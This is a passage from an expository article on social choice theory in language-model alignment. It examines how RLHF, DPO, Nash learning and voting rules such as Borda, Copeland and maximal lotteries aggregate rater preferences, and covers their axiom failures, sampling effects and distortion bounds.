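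*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) proves that the converse also holds. It considers rules that use only the current Borda counts in each round, always remove the lowest, and then recount. Such a rule is Condorcet-consistent if and only if it never removes a response with an above-average count. The counts alone can't rule out that such a response is the Condorcet winner. The colour profile and the last section's second profile have the same counts but different Condorcet winners, so a rule that removed either red or blue in the first round would fail on one of them.

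In this family, Baldwin removes the fewest responses possible in each round, and Nanson removes the most that Condorcet consistency allows. A version that Goto and Nakada call strict Nanson falls between them and removes only the responses strictly below average.

When there is no Condorcet winner, Nanson's and Baldwin's rules can choose different winners. In Young's profile of sixty voters, X has a Borda count of 58, Y has 69 and Z has 53. Nanson's rule removes both X and Z because they fall below the average of 60, so Y wins. Baldwin's rule removes only Z, and X then beats Y by 33 to 27. Black's rule selects Y, the Borda winner.

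This repair depends on Borda scores. Goto and Nakada cite a 1973 result by John Smith that, among elimination rules that award points by place, only those using Borda scores always select the Condorcet winner when one exists. Instant-runoff voting also eliminates and recounts, but it scores by first places, so it can eliminate a Condorcet winner.

#### What repeated counting costs

With the Borda count, if two groups of raters each rank one response above another, the combined group does too. If one group is tied between them, the combined group has the other group's preference. Goto and Nakada prove that no rule in their family has this property.

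In one example, twelve raters form a perfect cycle: four rank b, a, c, four rank c, b, a, and four rank a, c, b, so all three responses tie. In a separate group of six, three rank a, b, c, one ranks c, a, b, and two rank b, c, a. Here c is eliminated, and a then beats b by 4 to 2. When all eighteen raters are pooled, c is still eliminated first, but b beats a by 10 to 8. Adding the tied group therefore changes the winner from a to b. When a developer collects ratings in batches, two batches can both select the same response separately but a different one when pooled, or a tied batch can decide the outcome.

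The rules are also laborious to count by hand, though computers remove that objection. The University of Melbourne has used these rules for elections, and so did Marquette, Michigan, until it repealed them in 1933 because the count was complex.

Reward-model training could in principle imitate Baldwin's rule. The developer would fit the scores, remove the lowest-scoring response and all its comparisons, and fit again. If every pair has equal weight and each response's score can vary independently, each fit ranks the remaining responses by Borda count. To imitate Nanson's rule, the developer would instead remove every response that won half its comparisons or fewer.

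Goto and Nakada study elections, so their evidence for these rules is mathematical. The language-model experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues and by Maura-Rivero and colleagues don't use Baldwin's or Nanson's rule. How well either rule would work in training is an open question. One difficulty is that elimination requires a fixed list of responses, but a reward model also has to score responses that aren't on the list.

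### No single score

The fourth route gives up on scores. Imagine a game in which two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the majority margin of its response over the other's, and the second player loses the same amount. This makes it a *zero-sum game*. A *maximal lottery* is a way of choosing at random that never loses on average, whatever the opponent names:

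Σ p(y) · M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every response z.

Here p(y) is the probability of naming y, M(y, z) is the margin of y over z, and the sum runs over y. At least one such lottery always exists, and linear programming finds one efficiently when there are few enough responses to list.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery picks it every time. Any lottery that sometimes picks something else loses on average to one that always picks the Condorcet winner. On the colour profile, the maximal lottery therefore picks blue with probability 1.

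#### Solving a cycle

Suppose A beats B by a margin a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c. No response is safe to name every time, so the lottery has to mix. Against an opponent who names A, it gains c whenever it names C and loses a whenever it names B. For a maximal lottery here, gains and losses balance against each response:

- against A: p(C) · c = p(B) · a
- against B: p(A) · a = p(C) · b
- against C: p(B) · b = p(A) · c

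In the solution, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = b : c : a.

In the sixty-voter profile, X beats Y by 6, Y beats Z by 24 and Z beats X by 10. The lottery selects X with probability 24/40, or 60%, Y with 25% and Z with 15%. Y would win under Borda, maximin, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze, but the lottery gives it only the second-highest probability. X ranks first because it loses only to Z, and selecting Z is risky because Z loses to Y by a wide margin.

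This can lower an option's probability when voters rank it higher. Suppose five of the eight voters who rank Z, Y, X move X up one place, to Z, X, Y. X now beats Y by 16 instead of 6, and the other margins stay the same. X's probability falls from 60% to 48%, while Z's rises from 15% to 32% because Y, the main threat to Z, has become easier to beat.

#### Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, trains a language model on a game of this kind. A neural network estimates the chance that a rater prefers one response to another. Two language models then compete to produce the response that raters prefer. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

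Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this solution is a maximal lottery. If N raters all have a strict preference, the share who prefer y to z is

P(y, z) = ½ + M(y, z)/(2N).

Replacing margins with shares only rescales every payoff and adds a constant, so the best strategies stay the same. The result still holds when some raters are indifferent, provided they are equally likely to pick either response. Indifferent raters may tend to pick the first response they see, so it is sensible to randomise the order.

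The equivalence assumes an accurate preference network and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty, the result is again a compromise with what the starting model tended to produce.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a further reason to prefer maximal lotteries, a theorem that Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved in 2020. It shows that, under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, there is only one way to meet probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions, and its top choice is the maximal lottery. Independence here means that the comparison between two lotteries depends only on preferences over the responses in them. A response's probability can still change when another response is removed. Removing Z from the sixty-voter profile raises X from 60% to 100% and lowers Y from 25% to zero. Halpern and colleagues make a separate argument for Nash learning,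 that it has optimal welfare guarantees.

#### How often there is no winner

If Condorcet winners almost always existed, the lottery would rarely randomize among responses. Cycles are uncommon with few responses and few raters. If three raters each pick at random from the six possible rankings of three responses, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, with three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assume that every rater draws a ranking at random from the same distribution, which can favour some responses, but only within fixed bounds.

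A Condorcet winner can exist even when lower-ranked responses form a cycle, so Liu and colleagues treat cycles and Condorcet winners separately. For n responses and an odd number m of raters, they show that the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly as n^(1 − 2m/(m + 1)). With three raters, this is 1/√n, so having a hundred times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. With five raters, the same increase makes one about 22 times less likely.

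A reward model can reproduce the direction of every majority if and only if there is no cycle. Even without a cycle, Bradley–Terry fitting may not find suitable scores, as the colour profile showed. Nash learning without a penalty gives more than one response a positive probability if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. In that case, barring ties, it uses at least three responses, because if it used only two, one would beat the other and an opponent who always named the stronger one would come out ahead.

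These rates reflect small panels of raters more than whole populations, because a population can have a clear Condorcet winner that a panel of three usually fails to identify. Suppose each rater has a 90% chance of preferring the favourite to any given rival. At least two of three raters will still prefer a particular rival 2.8% of the time. With a hundred rivals, the favourite beats all of them only about 6% of the time if the contests are independent. With 25 raters, its chance of losing any particular contest is less than one in a million.

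The assumption of bounded favouritism also fits poorly with the full range of possible text, most of which every rater would reject. It's more plausible for a large set of competent answers that differ in style. In that setting, Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest aiming for the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group by majority. A Smith set always exists, though for a request to summarise the French Revolution, it might contain many good summaries and no overall winner.

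Liu and colleagues see mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when the majorities form a cycle. In the colour profile, 40% of the raters put red first, yet the lottery never produces red. If 51% of raters agree on a first choice, the lottery always produces it, even if the other 49% all prefer something else.

#### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary RLHF on the small Gemma model from their favourite-colour experiment. They used an algorithm called self-play preference optimisation. In each round, the model produces several answers to the prompt. Each answer's reward is the average share of raters who prefer it to the other answers in the group, and reinforcement learning then makes the high-reward answers more likely. If the model leans towards red, blue earns a higher reward because most raters prefer it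 to red. The algorithm's final output is an average over all the rounds, because the individual rounds can cycle without converging.

On the colour profile, where RLHF had converged on red, this method produced blue with probability close to 1, and removing green did not change that. On the three-rater cycle, where RLHF had converged on green, the method produced each colour about a third of the time. All three results match the theory.

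The cycle is the weakest of these tests. All its margins are equal, so the correct answer is an even split, and two features of the training also pushed the model towards one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues increased a bonus for varied output and made a tenth of every batch an even sample of the three colours. These features didn't dominate, since the method still settled on blue when blue was the right answer. But an uneven cycle would have been a better test, such as the sixty-voter profile, where the answer is 60%, 25% and 15%.

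The experiment also skipped one of the hardest parts of Nash learning, which is using a neural network to estimate which response raters prefer. Instead, the training program looked up the exact share of voters who preferred one colour to another in a table, which is possible with three colours but not with open-ended text.

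## Do the guarantees survive sparse data and a reward model that generalises?

Most of the results so far assume that training can set each response's score freely and that raters compare every pair equally often. These assumptions rarely hold. When responses share parameters, Bradley–Terry training can rank a response below one that every rater likes less, and some Condorcet winners can never come first. When some pairs appear more often than others, the winner can depend on which responses the developer sampled.

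### Scores built from features

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it works from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case. Each response y has a list of numbers x(y), its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + θ₂x₂(y) + … + θ_d x_d(y).

A neural network has this form if training keeps its internal representation fixed and adjusts only the last layer. Ge and colleagues also assume that each rater's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features, with that rater's own weights θ, so the model could reproduce any one rater's ranking exactly.

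Even so, it may be unable to put the Condorcet winner first. Take three one-sided answers and a compromise, scored by three raters whose weights are (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, −2):

| Response | Features | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Answer 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Answer 3 | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| Compromise | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

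The compromise is everyone's second choice and beats each of the other three answers by 2 to 1. But the features of those three answers add up to zero, so under a linear reward their scores do too, whatever the weights. At least one of them therefore scores zero or more, while the compromise always scores exactly zero. No choice of loss, labels or data can make a linear reward rank the compromise alone in first place.

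Ge and colleagues accordingly ask for conditions that a linear reward can meet:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majorities form a ranking, and some linear reward can reproduce that ranking, the rule returns it.

When scores can vary freely, Bradley–Terry training meets the first condition, because the Borda count does. With linear scores it meets neither.

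### How training reverses a unanimous preference

The theorem covers rules that choose θ by minimising the sum of n(y, z) · ℓ(r(z) − r(y)), where n(y, z) is the number of raters who prefer y to z. Ge and colleagues prove that such a rule fails both conditions if ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and non-decreasing or strictly convex. The Bradley–Terry, exponential and hinge losses all qualify. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value of θ in the published proof, but they say that correcting it still establishes the theorem.)

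The proof uses three responses, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a numerical version of the example in which 60% of raters have weights (1, 1) and 40% have weights (−1, 0). The last column shows the Bradley–Terry fit when every pair counts equally.

| Response | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted score |
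|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.542 |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.540 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.283 |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.280 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rater prefers c′ to c, but the fitted model scores c higher. The fit also fails the second condition, because the weights (1, 1) would reproduce the majority ranking of a, a′, b, b′, c′, c.

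The reason is easier to see without the copies. Then 60% of raters rank a, b, c and the rest rank them in reverse, so the best fit spaces the scores evenly, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The only weights that produce those scores are (0.27, 0), which ignore the second feature, and that feature is why the majority prefers c′ to c. Adding the copies moves the weights only slightly, to about (0.26, 0.02), because c′ and c are so close together that ordering them wrongly adds 0.001 to the loss compared with a tie.

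*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes this as a limited budget. Disagreement between raters stops the weights from growing, because large score gaps on disputed pairs raise the loss. Training then puts the available weight on directions that appear often in the data or separate responses widely. A unanimous preference has little influence if its direction is rare and separates responses only slightly.

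In Rawat's example, the error is at the bottom of the ranking, and the Condorcet winner, a, still comes first. A small change moves the error to the top. If 60% of raters have weights (−1, 0.5) and 40% have weights (1, 1), with a′ at (2.01, 1), b′ at (1.01, 1) and c′ at (0.01, 0.03), the fit ranks c first, even though everyone prefers c′ to c and 60% of raters rank c′ first.

How much this matters depends on what the features capture. In the six-response example, the error disappears once the shift between originals and copies exceeds about 0.04, so it affects only near-duplicates. If two responses are close in the model's features because they are alike, confusing them does little harm. But a response giving a correct dose and one giving a dangerous dose may also be close if the features barely reflect the number.

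#### Majority labels and larger models

Majority labels, which give the Copeland ranking when scores can vary freely, solve only half of this problem. Ge and colleagues show that fitting to majorities can secure pairwise majority consistency, but that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto optimality for some profile. When no linear reward satisfies every majority, the rule has to reverse at least one, and it may reverse a unanimous one because the labels don't record the size of each majority.

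A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem either. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both conditions can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Three raters are enough in each case, but the number of responses in these examples grows with the size of the model. Polynomials of degree d need d(d + 1) + 2 responses in these examples, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Every fixed model of these kinds therefore fails on some dataset. A model flexible enough to give each response in a particular dataset its own score would still follow the Borda count on that dataset.

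The choice of data can also help. Under some further assumptions, a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons point in every direction of the feature space equally often and the two responses in each pair are the same distance apart. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail under these conditions.

Unanimity is rare among hundreds of people, so failures of Pareto optimality may seldom arise in ordinary preference data. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind a setting where the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The theorem means that, in this setting, a response can receive a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

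### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that never minimises a loss, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It works as follows:

1. For each response, count how many others it beats by majority.
2. List every pair on which all raters agree.
3. For first place, try the responses in order of their wins. For each one, use linear programming to check whether some weights θ rank it first while respecting every unanimous preference. Choose the first response that passes.
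4. Keep that choice and repeat the test for second place, then third, until the ranking is complete.
5. Use any weights that produce the ranking as the reward.

At least one ranking always passes, because each rater's own ranking comes from some θ and respects every unanimous preference. The number of linear programs grows at most with the square of the number of responses.

In the six-response example, a has five wins, a′ four, b three, b′ two, c′ one and c none. The weights (1, 1) produce this order, so the rule returns it. In the compromise example, the compromise has the most wins but fails the test for first place. Answer 1 has the next most wins and takes first place, and the final ranking matches Rater 1's.

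Rawat reports that the rule satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency, *majority consistency* and *winner monotonicity*. Majority consistency requires a response that most raters rank first to win, and winner monotonicity requires a winner to keep winning if it gains support. The list does not include Condorcet consistency, which the compromise example shows no linear rule can satisfy.

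Rawat also compared leximax Copeland with Bradley–Terry fitting on the six-response example, using noisy labels, 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair, and 30 random seeds. Bradley–Terry violated Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency more often as the data grew, because more data brings the fit closer to the faulty optimum. At 2,000 comparisons per pair, it violated both conditions on every seed. Leximax Copeland never violated Pareto optimality and had stopped violating pairwise majority consistency by 100 comparisons per pair.

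Both methods most often ranked response *a* first, and the worse-off group valued the top response equally under both. The simulation confirms the theorem on an example built to prove it, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in real data.

### Repair by linear programming

Leximax Copeland depends on the assumption that each rater's ranking comes from the model's own features. If no θ respects every unanimous preference, it cannot fill even the first place. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption and instead give each response y its own correction, or *slack*, s(y):

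r(y) = θ · x(y) + s(y).

A linear program then finds the weights and corrections that minimise the total size of the corrections, whether positive or negative. For every unanimous or majority preference, the preferred response must score higher than the other by at least a fixed margin η, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1.

If the majorities contain a cycle, the method first drops enough majority preferences to break every cycle, but it never drops a unanimous preference. A Condorcet winner loses to nothing, so it cannot be part of a cycle. All its victories therefore remain in the program, and it gets the highest score. In the compromise example, the weights (η, 0) and a slack of 2η for the compromise are enough.

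The guarantees cover only the responses in the program, because a new response has no slack and its score comes from θ alone. To improve generalisation, a second version adds a penalty, with adjustable strength λ, for each preference that the linear part fails to satisfy by the margin.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements meant to express common ground. In each session, five people ranked four statements. The researchers combined 500 sessions, or 2,000 statements, with 768 features each. They then discarded the slack and counted how many group preferences the linear part reversed.

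| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Smallest total slack | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Slack with penalty | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The gap is large, but these are the same preferences that the two programs used to choose their weights. The result shows that a linear reward can fit most of these majorities, but it doesn't test how well the reward would rank new statements. Bradley–Terry is fitted to individual judgements rather than majorities, so some of its disagreement with the majorities comes from following a different rule. A linear model fitted to majority labels would have been a more informative comparison.

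Total slack is also hard to interpret on its own, because choosing a smaller margin reduces it. The first version needed a total of about 0.002 at η = 0.00001. Ranking every statement by slack alone, without using the features, would have needed at most 0.02.

### What a few labels can establish

The repair above assumes the majorities are known, but preference datasets often contain one label per pair and none for most pairs. Suppose there are nine responses and one label for each of the 36 pairs. Each response then appears in only eight labels, so with 17 or more raters, more than half have never judged it and might all rank it first. Any of the nine responses could therefore still be the Condorcet winner. To be certain of the majority on even one pair, a developer with 17 raters needs nine of them to give the same label for that pair.

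Estimating a result takes less data than establishing it with certainty, and the Borda count has an advantage here. A response's Borda count depends on its average win rate, which can be estimated from comparisons with randomly chosen rivals even if no pair repeats. About 384 comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within 5 percentage points 95% of the time. For 100 responses, that comes to about 19,200 comparisons, because each one counts towards two responses. This averages about four comparisons for each of the 4,950 pairs, while identifying a 60–40 majority takes about 67 per pair.

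A reward model can fill some gaps by generalising from similar responses, but the quality of its features limits how accurately it predicts the missing majorities.

### How sampling changes the winner

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. If μ(z) is the chance of drawing response z for a comparison, the formula for the trained model is the same as in RLHF, with the score

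r(y) = Σ μ(z) · P(y, z).

P(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z, and the sum includes y itself, with P(y, y) = ½. The score is therefore y's average win rate, weighted by how often each alternative is sampled. If all alternatives are sampled equally often, ranking them by score gives the Borda ranking.

In the colour profile, 40% of raters prefer red to blue, everyone prefers red to green, and 60% prefer blue to green. If red and blue appear equally often, the scores depend on green's share of the samples:

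| Green's share | Red's score | Blue's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.58 | red |
| 33% | 0.63 | 0.57 | red |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 | tie |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.55 | blue |

Sampling green less often gives red fewer easy wins. Red's score exceeds blue's by 0.5 times green's share, minus 0.1, however the remaining samples divide between red and blue. Blue therefore overtakes red when green's share falls below 20%. The winner under the Bradley–Terry loss also switches from red to blue at exactly 20%.

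Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO favour the Condorcet winner for every set of preferences. But whenever there is a Condorcet winner, some distribution gives it the highest score. If nearly all samples are the Condorcet winner, every other response is compared almost only with it and scores below ½, while the Condorcet winner scores about ½. Choosing such a distribution, however, requires knowing something about the answer in advance.

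Chen and colleagues show that even when the majorities form a ranking, a change in sampling can sometimes move the best response to any position except last. Sampling can't change the order if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so this is a problem only for preferences that the model doesn't fit.

#### Near-duplicate responses

Developers can change the sampling unintentionally by including several versions of one answer. Suppose the colour profile has several shades of blue that raters cannot tell apart, and each shade appears as often as red and as green. The winner then depends on the number of shades, even though raters' opinions of red, blue and green stay the same. With one shade, green makes up a third of the sampled answers and red wins. With three, green's share falls to a fifth and red ties with the blues. With four, the blues win.

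Voting theorists call such near-duplicates *clones*. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard regularised Bradley–Terry fit is not robust to approximate clones. They propose a weighted version that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. The standard fit matches predicted win rates to observed ones, and the weighted version does the same with weighted win rates. When they trained neural networks with both methods, approximate clones affected the standard one significantly more.

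Weighting makes the outcome more stable, but it isn't designed to select the Condorcet winner. If the four shades of blue share the weight of a single response, green's share returns to a third and red wins again. In this profile, the clones happened to help the Condorcet winner.

Adding clones of other responses doesn't change the Condorcet winner, since the clones lose to it just as the originals do. When there is no Condorcet winner, clones can change the result under some majority rules. For example, in a cycle where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each response has one win under the Copeland rule. If we add a copy of Y that every rater places just below Y, X and Y have two wins each, while Z still has one.

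#### Training on the model's own responses

Many developers train in rounds, with the latest model generating the responses for the next comparisons. The model's preferences then affect the sampling, which in turn affects the next model. Chen and colleagues describe this loop with three settings:

- λ is the share of samples that come from the current model, with the rest coming from a fixed source;
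- α measures how far the reference model, which the penalty keeps training close to, follows the current model instead of staying fixed;
- β sets how strongly scores change the probabilities.

Consider a cycle of three responses in which each majority has a share of ½ + a. If the fixed source and fixed reference both treat the responses equally, an even split is a stationary point of the process. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable if

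α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

The model then keeps circling the even split without settling on it. If it gives one response more often than the others, the next round rewards the response that beats that one, and so on around the cycle.

For 2-to-1 majorities, a is 1/6. With a fixed reference (α = 0) and all samples from the current model (λ = 1), the process becomes unstable when β exceeds about 10.4. At α = 0.9, the threshold drops to about 4.5. If the reference is always the current model, the process is unstable for any positive β and λ. Taking half the samples from the fixed source doubles the first two thresholds. The self-play algorithm in the colour experiments avoided this problem by averaging over rounds.

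When preferences have a clear order of the kind the Bradley–Terry model produces, the same loop concentrates probability on the best response, which is the Condorcet winner. With α = 1, that response's probability approaches 1. A developer who wants only that response may welcome this result, but the model's responses lose their variety.

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes. For each pair among four responses, they picked an attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 with a strong order. They then applied the update formula for 3,000 rounds, without training a language model. As predicted, higher values of α and of β times λ produced larger oscillations in the sets with cycles and more concentrated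 distributions in the sets with a strong order. The random choice of attribute can itself create cycles, so the 118 cases are not an estimate of how common cycles are among real raters.

### The cost of asking raters

If existing data leaves the majorities uncertain, a developer can collect more. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies how many questions this takes when each one asks a rater to name their next favourite response. It compares the number of questions an algorithm asks with the fewest that someone who already knew every ranking would need to ask to prove the result. The largest possible ratio between the two is the *competitive ratio*.

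For m responses, the best achievable ratios are:

| Rule | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 |
| One point for each of a rater's top k responses (k from 2 to m − 1) | k |
| Borda | at least 3, at most proportional to √m |
| Any Condorcet-consistent rule | proportional to m |

Some scoring rules have a high ratio, such as m − 1 for the rule that gives a point to every option except a rater's last choice. But every Condorcet-consistent rule has a high ratio in the worst case.

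The proof places the decisive votes at the bottom of long rankings. Suppose 1,000 raters rank 100 responses. 499 raters put w first and c second, and four others rank w and c in the middle. The remaining 497 put w and c in the last two places, and only two of them prefer w to c. Those two raters make w the Condorcet winner. If they preferred c to w instead, c would be the Condorcet winner. An algorithm has no way to identify those two raters in advance, so in the worst case it has to question nearly all 497 down to second-last place, which takes at least 49,104 questions. Someone who already knew which questions to ask could prove the result with 1,093.

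Real votes are much easier. Shah and Yu ran an algorithm that asks raters for their rankings one place at a time and stops questioning those who have already placed every possible winner. They tested it on at least 7,000 real voting profiles for each rule. Its median ratio was typically close to 2, including for Copeland and maximin, and was slightly better for Borda. The ratio did not clearly rise with the number of responses.

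Naming a favourite among 100 long responses is also much harder than comparing two. With pairwise questions, a developer can run a knockout, in which the winner of each contest faces the next response. A Condorcet winner would win all its contests, so the developer only has to check the final survivor against the responses it hasn't faced. For 100 responses, this takes at most 197 contests, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair. If every majority is at least 60–40, about 260 labels per contest give the Condorcet winner a 95% chance of winning all 99 of its contests, or at most about 51,000 labels in total. If the survivor loses one of its final checks, and the labels identified every majority correctly, there is no Condorcet winner.

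## Is the Condorcet winner the right response to train toward?

Finding the Condorcet winner takes extra labels and usually a change to the training method. A developer therefore needs a reason to prefer it to the Borda winner, which ordinary training tends to favour. The main argument against the Condorcet winner is that majority votes don't measure how much people care.

### Majorities and strength of preference

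Economists call the value a person places on an outcome its *utility*. Suppose the raters in the colour profile have these utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two raters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of three raters | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for all five | 4.7 | 1.8 | 3 |

The rankings are the same as before, so blue is still the Condorcet winner and red still wins the Borda count. Red also has the higher total, because if we switched from red to blue, the first two raters would each lose a full point and the other three would each gain only 0.1.

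But Borda doesn't reliably select the response with the higher total. Suppose instead that the first two raters value blue at 0.8, just below green, and the other three value red at only 0.1. The rankings haven't changed, so Borda still selects red, but blue's total is now 4.6 and red's is 2.3.

Borda also switches to blue if the developer leaves out green. So in the first case, it picked the better colour only because the developer had included green, which no rater ranks first.

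There is also a positive argument for the majority's choice. If the model answers red, three of the five raters would have preferred blue. If it answers blue, the other two would have preferred red, but they are outnumbered. Anyone who doubts that strength of feeling can be compared between people has reason to side with the three. For every response except the Condorcet winner, a majority would prefer some particular alternative. In a Condorcet cycle this is true of every response, so the argument gives no guidance.

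Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses. A developer may want such a compromise on a disputed question. Critics reply that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### Distortion

Rankings don't reveal utilities, so any rule that uses only rankings will sometimes miss the response with the highest average. *Distortion* measures how bad this can get:

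distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the rule achieves.

Selecting blue under the first set of utilities gives a ratio of 4.7/3, or about 1.57, where 1 is perfect. A rule's distortion is its worst ratio over all the utilities the raters might have.

The classical theory assumes that raters always choose the response they prefer, however slight the preference. In the earlier example, three raters had different favourites but all ranked the same compromise answer second. That answer is the Condorcet winner and also wins the Borda count. But if each rater values only their favourite and is almost indifferent among the rest, the compromise is worth almost nothing to anyone. In this theory, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule therefore have infinite distortion.

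Among rules that always pick a single winner, plurality has the lowest distortion, which is proportional to the square of the number of responses. Gölz and colleagues consider this a weakness of the classical framework, since few voting theorists would recommend plurality.

#### When choices are noisy

Their own analysis assumes that raters are less consistent when they care less. Each rater has a private utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses x over y with probability

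σ(κ · (u(x) − u(y))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to each rater separately, so raters can want quite different things. The number κ (β in papers on distortion) measures how reliably raters' choices follow their utilities. Each rater may supply just one comparison, the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently from a fixed distribution, and the number of raters grows without limit.

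The results depend on one quantity:

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

Gölz and colleagues prove that when training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, Nash learning, which produces a maximal lottery, has a distortion of exactly D(κ). In this setting, RLHF selects the Borda winner, and DPO is equivalent to RLHF. Both have a distortion of at most D(κ)².

| Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | κ | Nash learning | Upper bound for Borda, RLHF and DPO |
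|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

Borda's true worst case may be lower than the last column shows. But with three or more responses, it is always higher than D(κ), and for large κ it is at least about κ, which is roughly twice the figure for Nash learning.

So the bounds don't favour Borda, even though they are based on average utility, which reflects the intensity that majority rule is criticised for ignoring. The proof relies on the fact that if raters choose w over y at least half the time, w's average utility is at least 1/D(κ) of y's. A Condorcet winner is chosen at least half the time against every other response, including the one with the highest average utility, so its distortion is at most D(κ). When there is a cycle, a maximal lottery has the same property on average.

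The Borda winner may lose to the best response head to head. It is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the best response when both are compared with the responses the developer sampled. The proof therefore has to compare the two indirectly, through those sampled responses, which introduces the factor D(κ) twice. When there is a cycle, a Copeland winner may also lose to the best response. Ties aside, it either beats each rival directly or beats another response that beats that rival, so the same reasoning limits its distortion to D(κ)².

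Noise also changes the winner in the colour example. With the first set of utilities and κ = 4.6, the two red supporters choose red over blue 99% of the time. The three blue supporters, who barely prefer blue, choose red 39% of the time. Overall, red wins 63% of its comparisons with blue and becomes the Condorcet winner. Blue regains its majority only when κ exceeds about 16, which is when its supporters choose it more than five times out of six.

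The argument therefore depends on whether people with mild preferences choose inconsistently. Often they do, but a rater with a firm habit, such as always picking the shorter of two good answers, will choose consistently even when the difference is trivial. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that choices stop revealing intensity as they become deterministic. D(κ) then grows without limit, and the theory reduces to its classical result.

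#### Why some loss is unavoidable

If each rater makes only one comparison and there are many responses, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below D(κ). Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing a population whose comparisons don't reveal which response is best.

Suppose κ = 4.6 and 2.3% of raters value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses the special response, while the second chooses it about 49% of the time. The two effects cancel, so raters split 50–50 on every pair of responses.

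The special response has an average utility of about 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for the others, a ratio of 2.34. But the comparisons look like coin tosses, so no rule can find the special response except by luck. If raters supply several comparisons each, a more elaborate rule might identify the enthusiasts from the pattern in their answers. The limit still applies to Borda, maximal lotteries, and any other rule that gives little probability to a response that loses every head-to-head contest.

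These bounds are for worst cases, and they change with the assumptions. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that utilities are weighted sums of d features. The best distortion for a randomised rule that knows each response's features is then proportional to √d, whatever the number of responses. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) calculated exact distortion values for randomised rules that award points by place. With few alternatives, these values were much better than the general bounds and led to different recommendations, so a developer comparing four responses to a prompt shouldn't choose a rule by its bound for thousands of responses.

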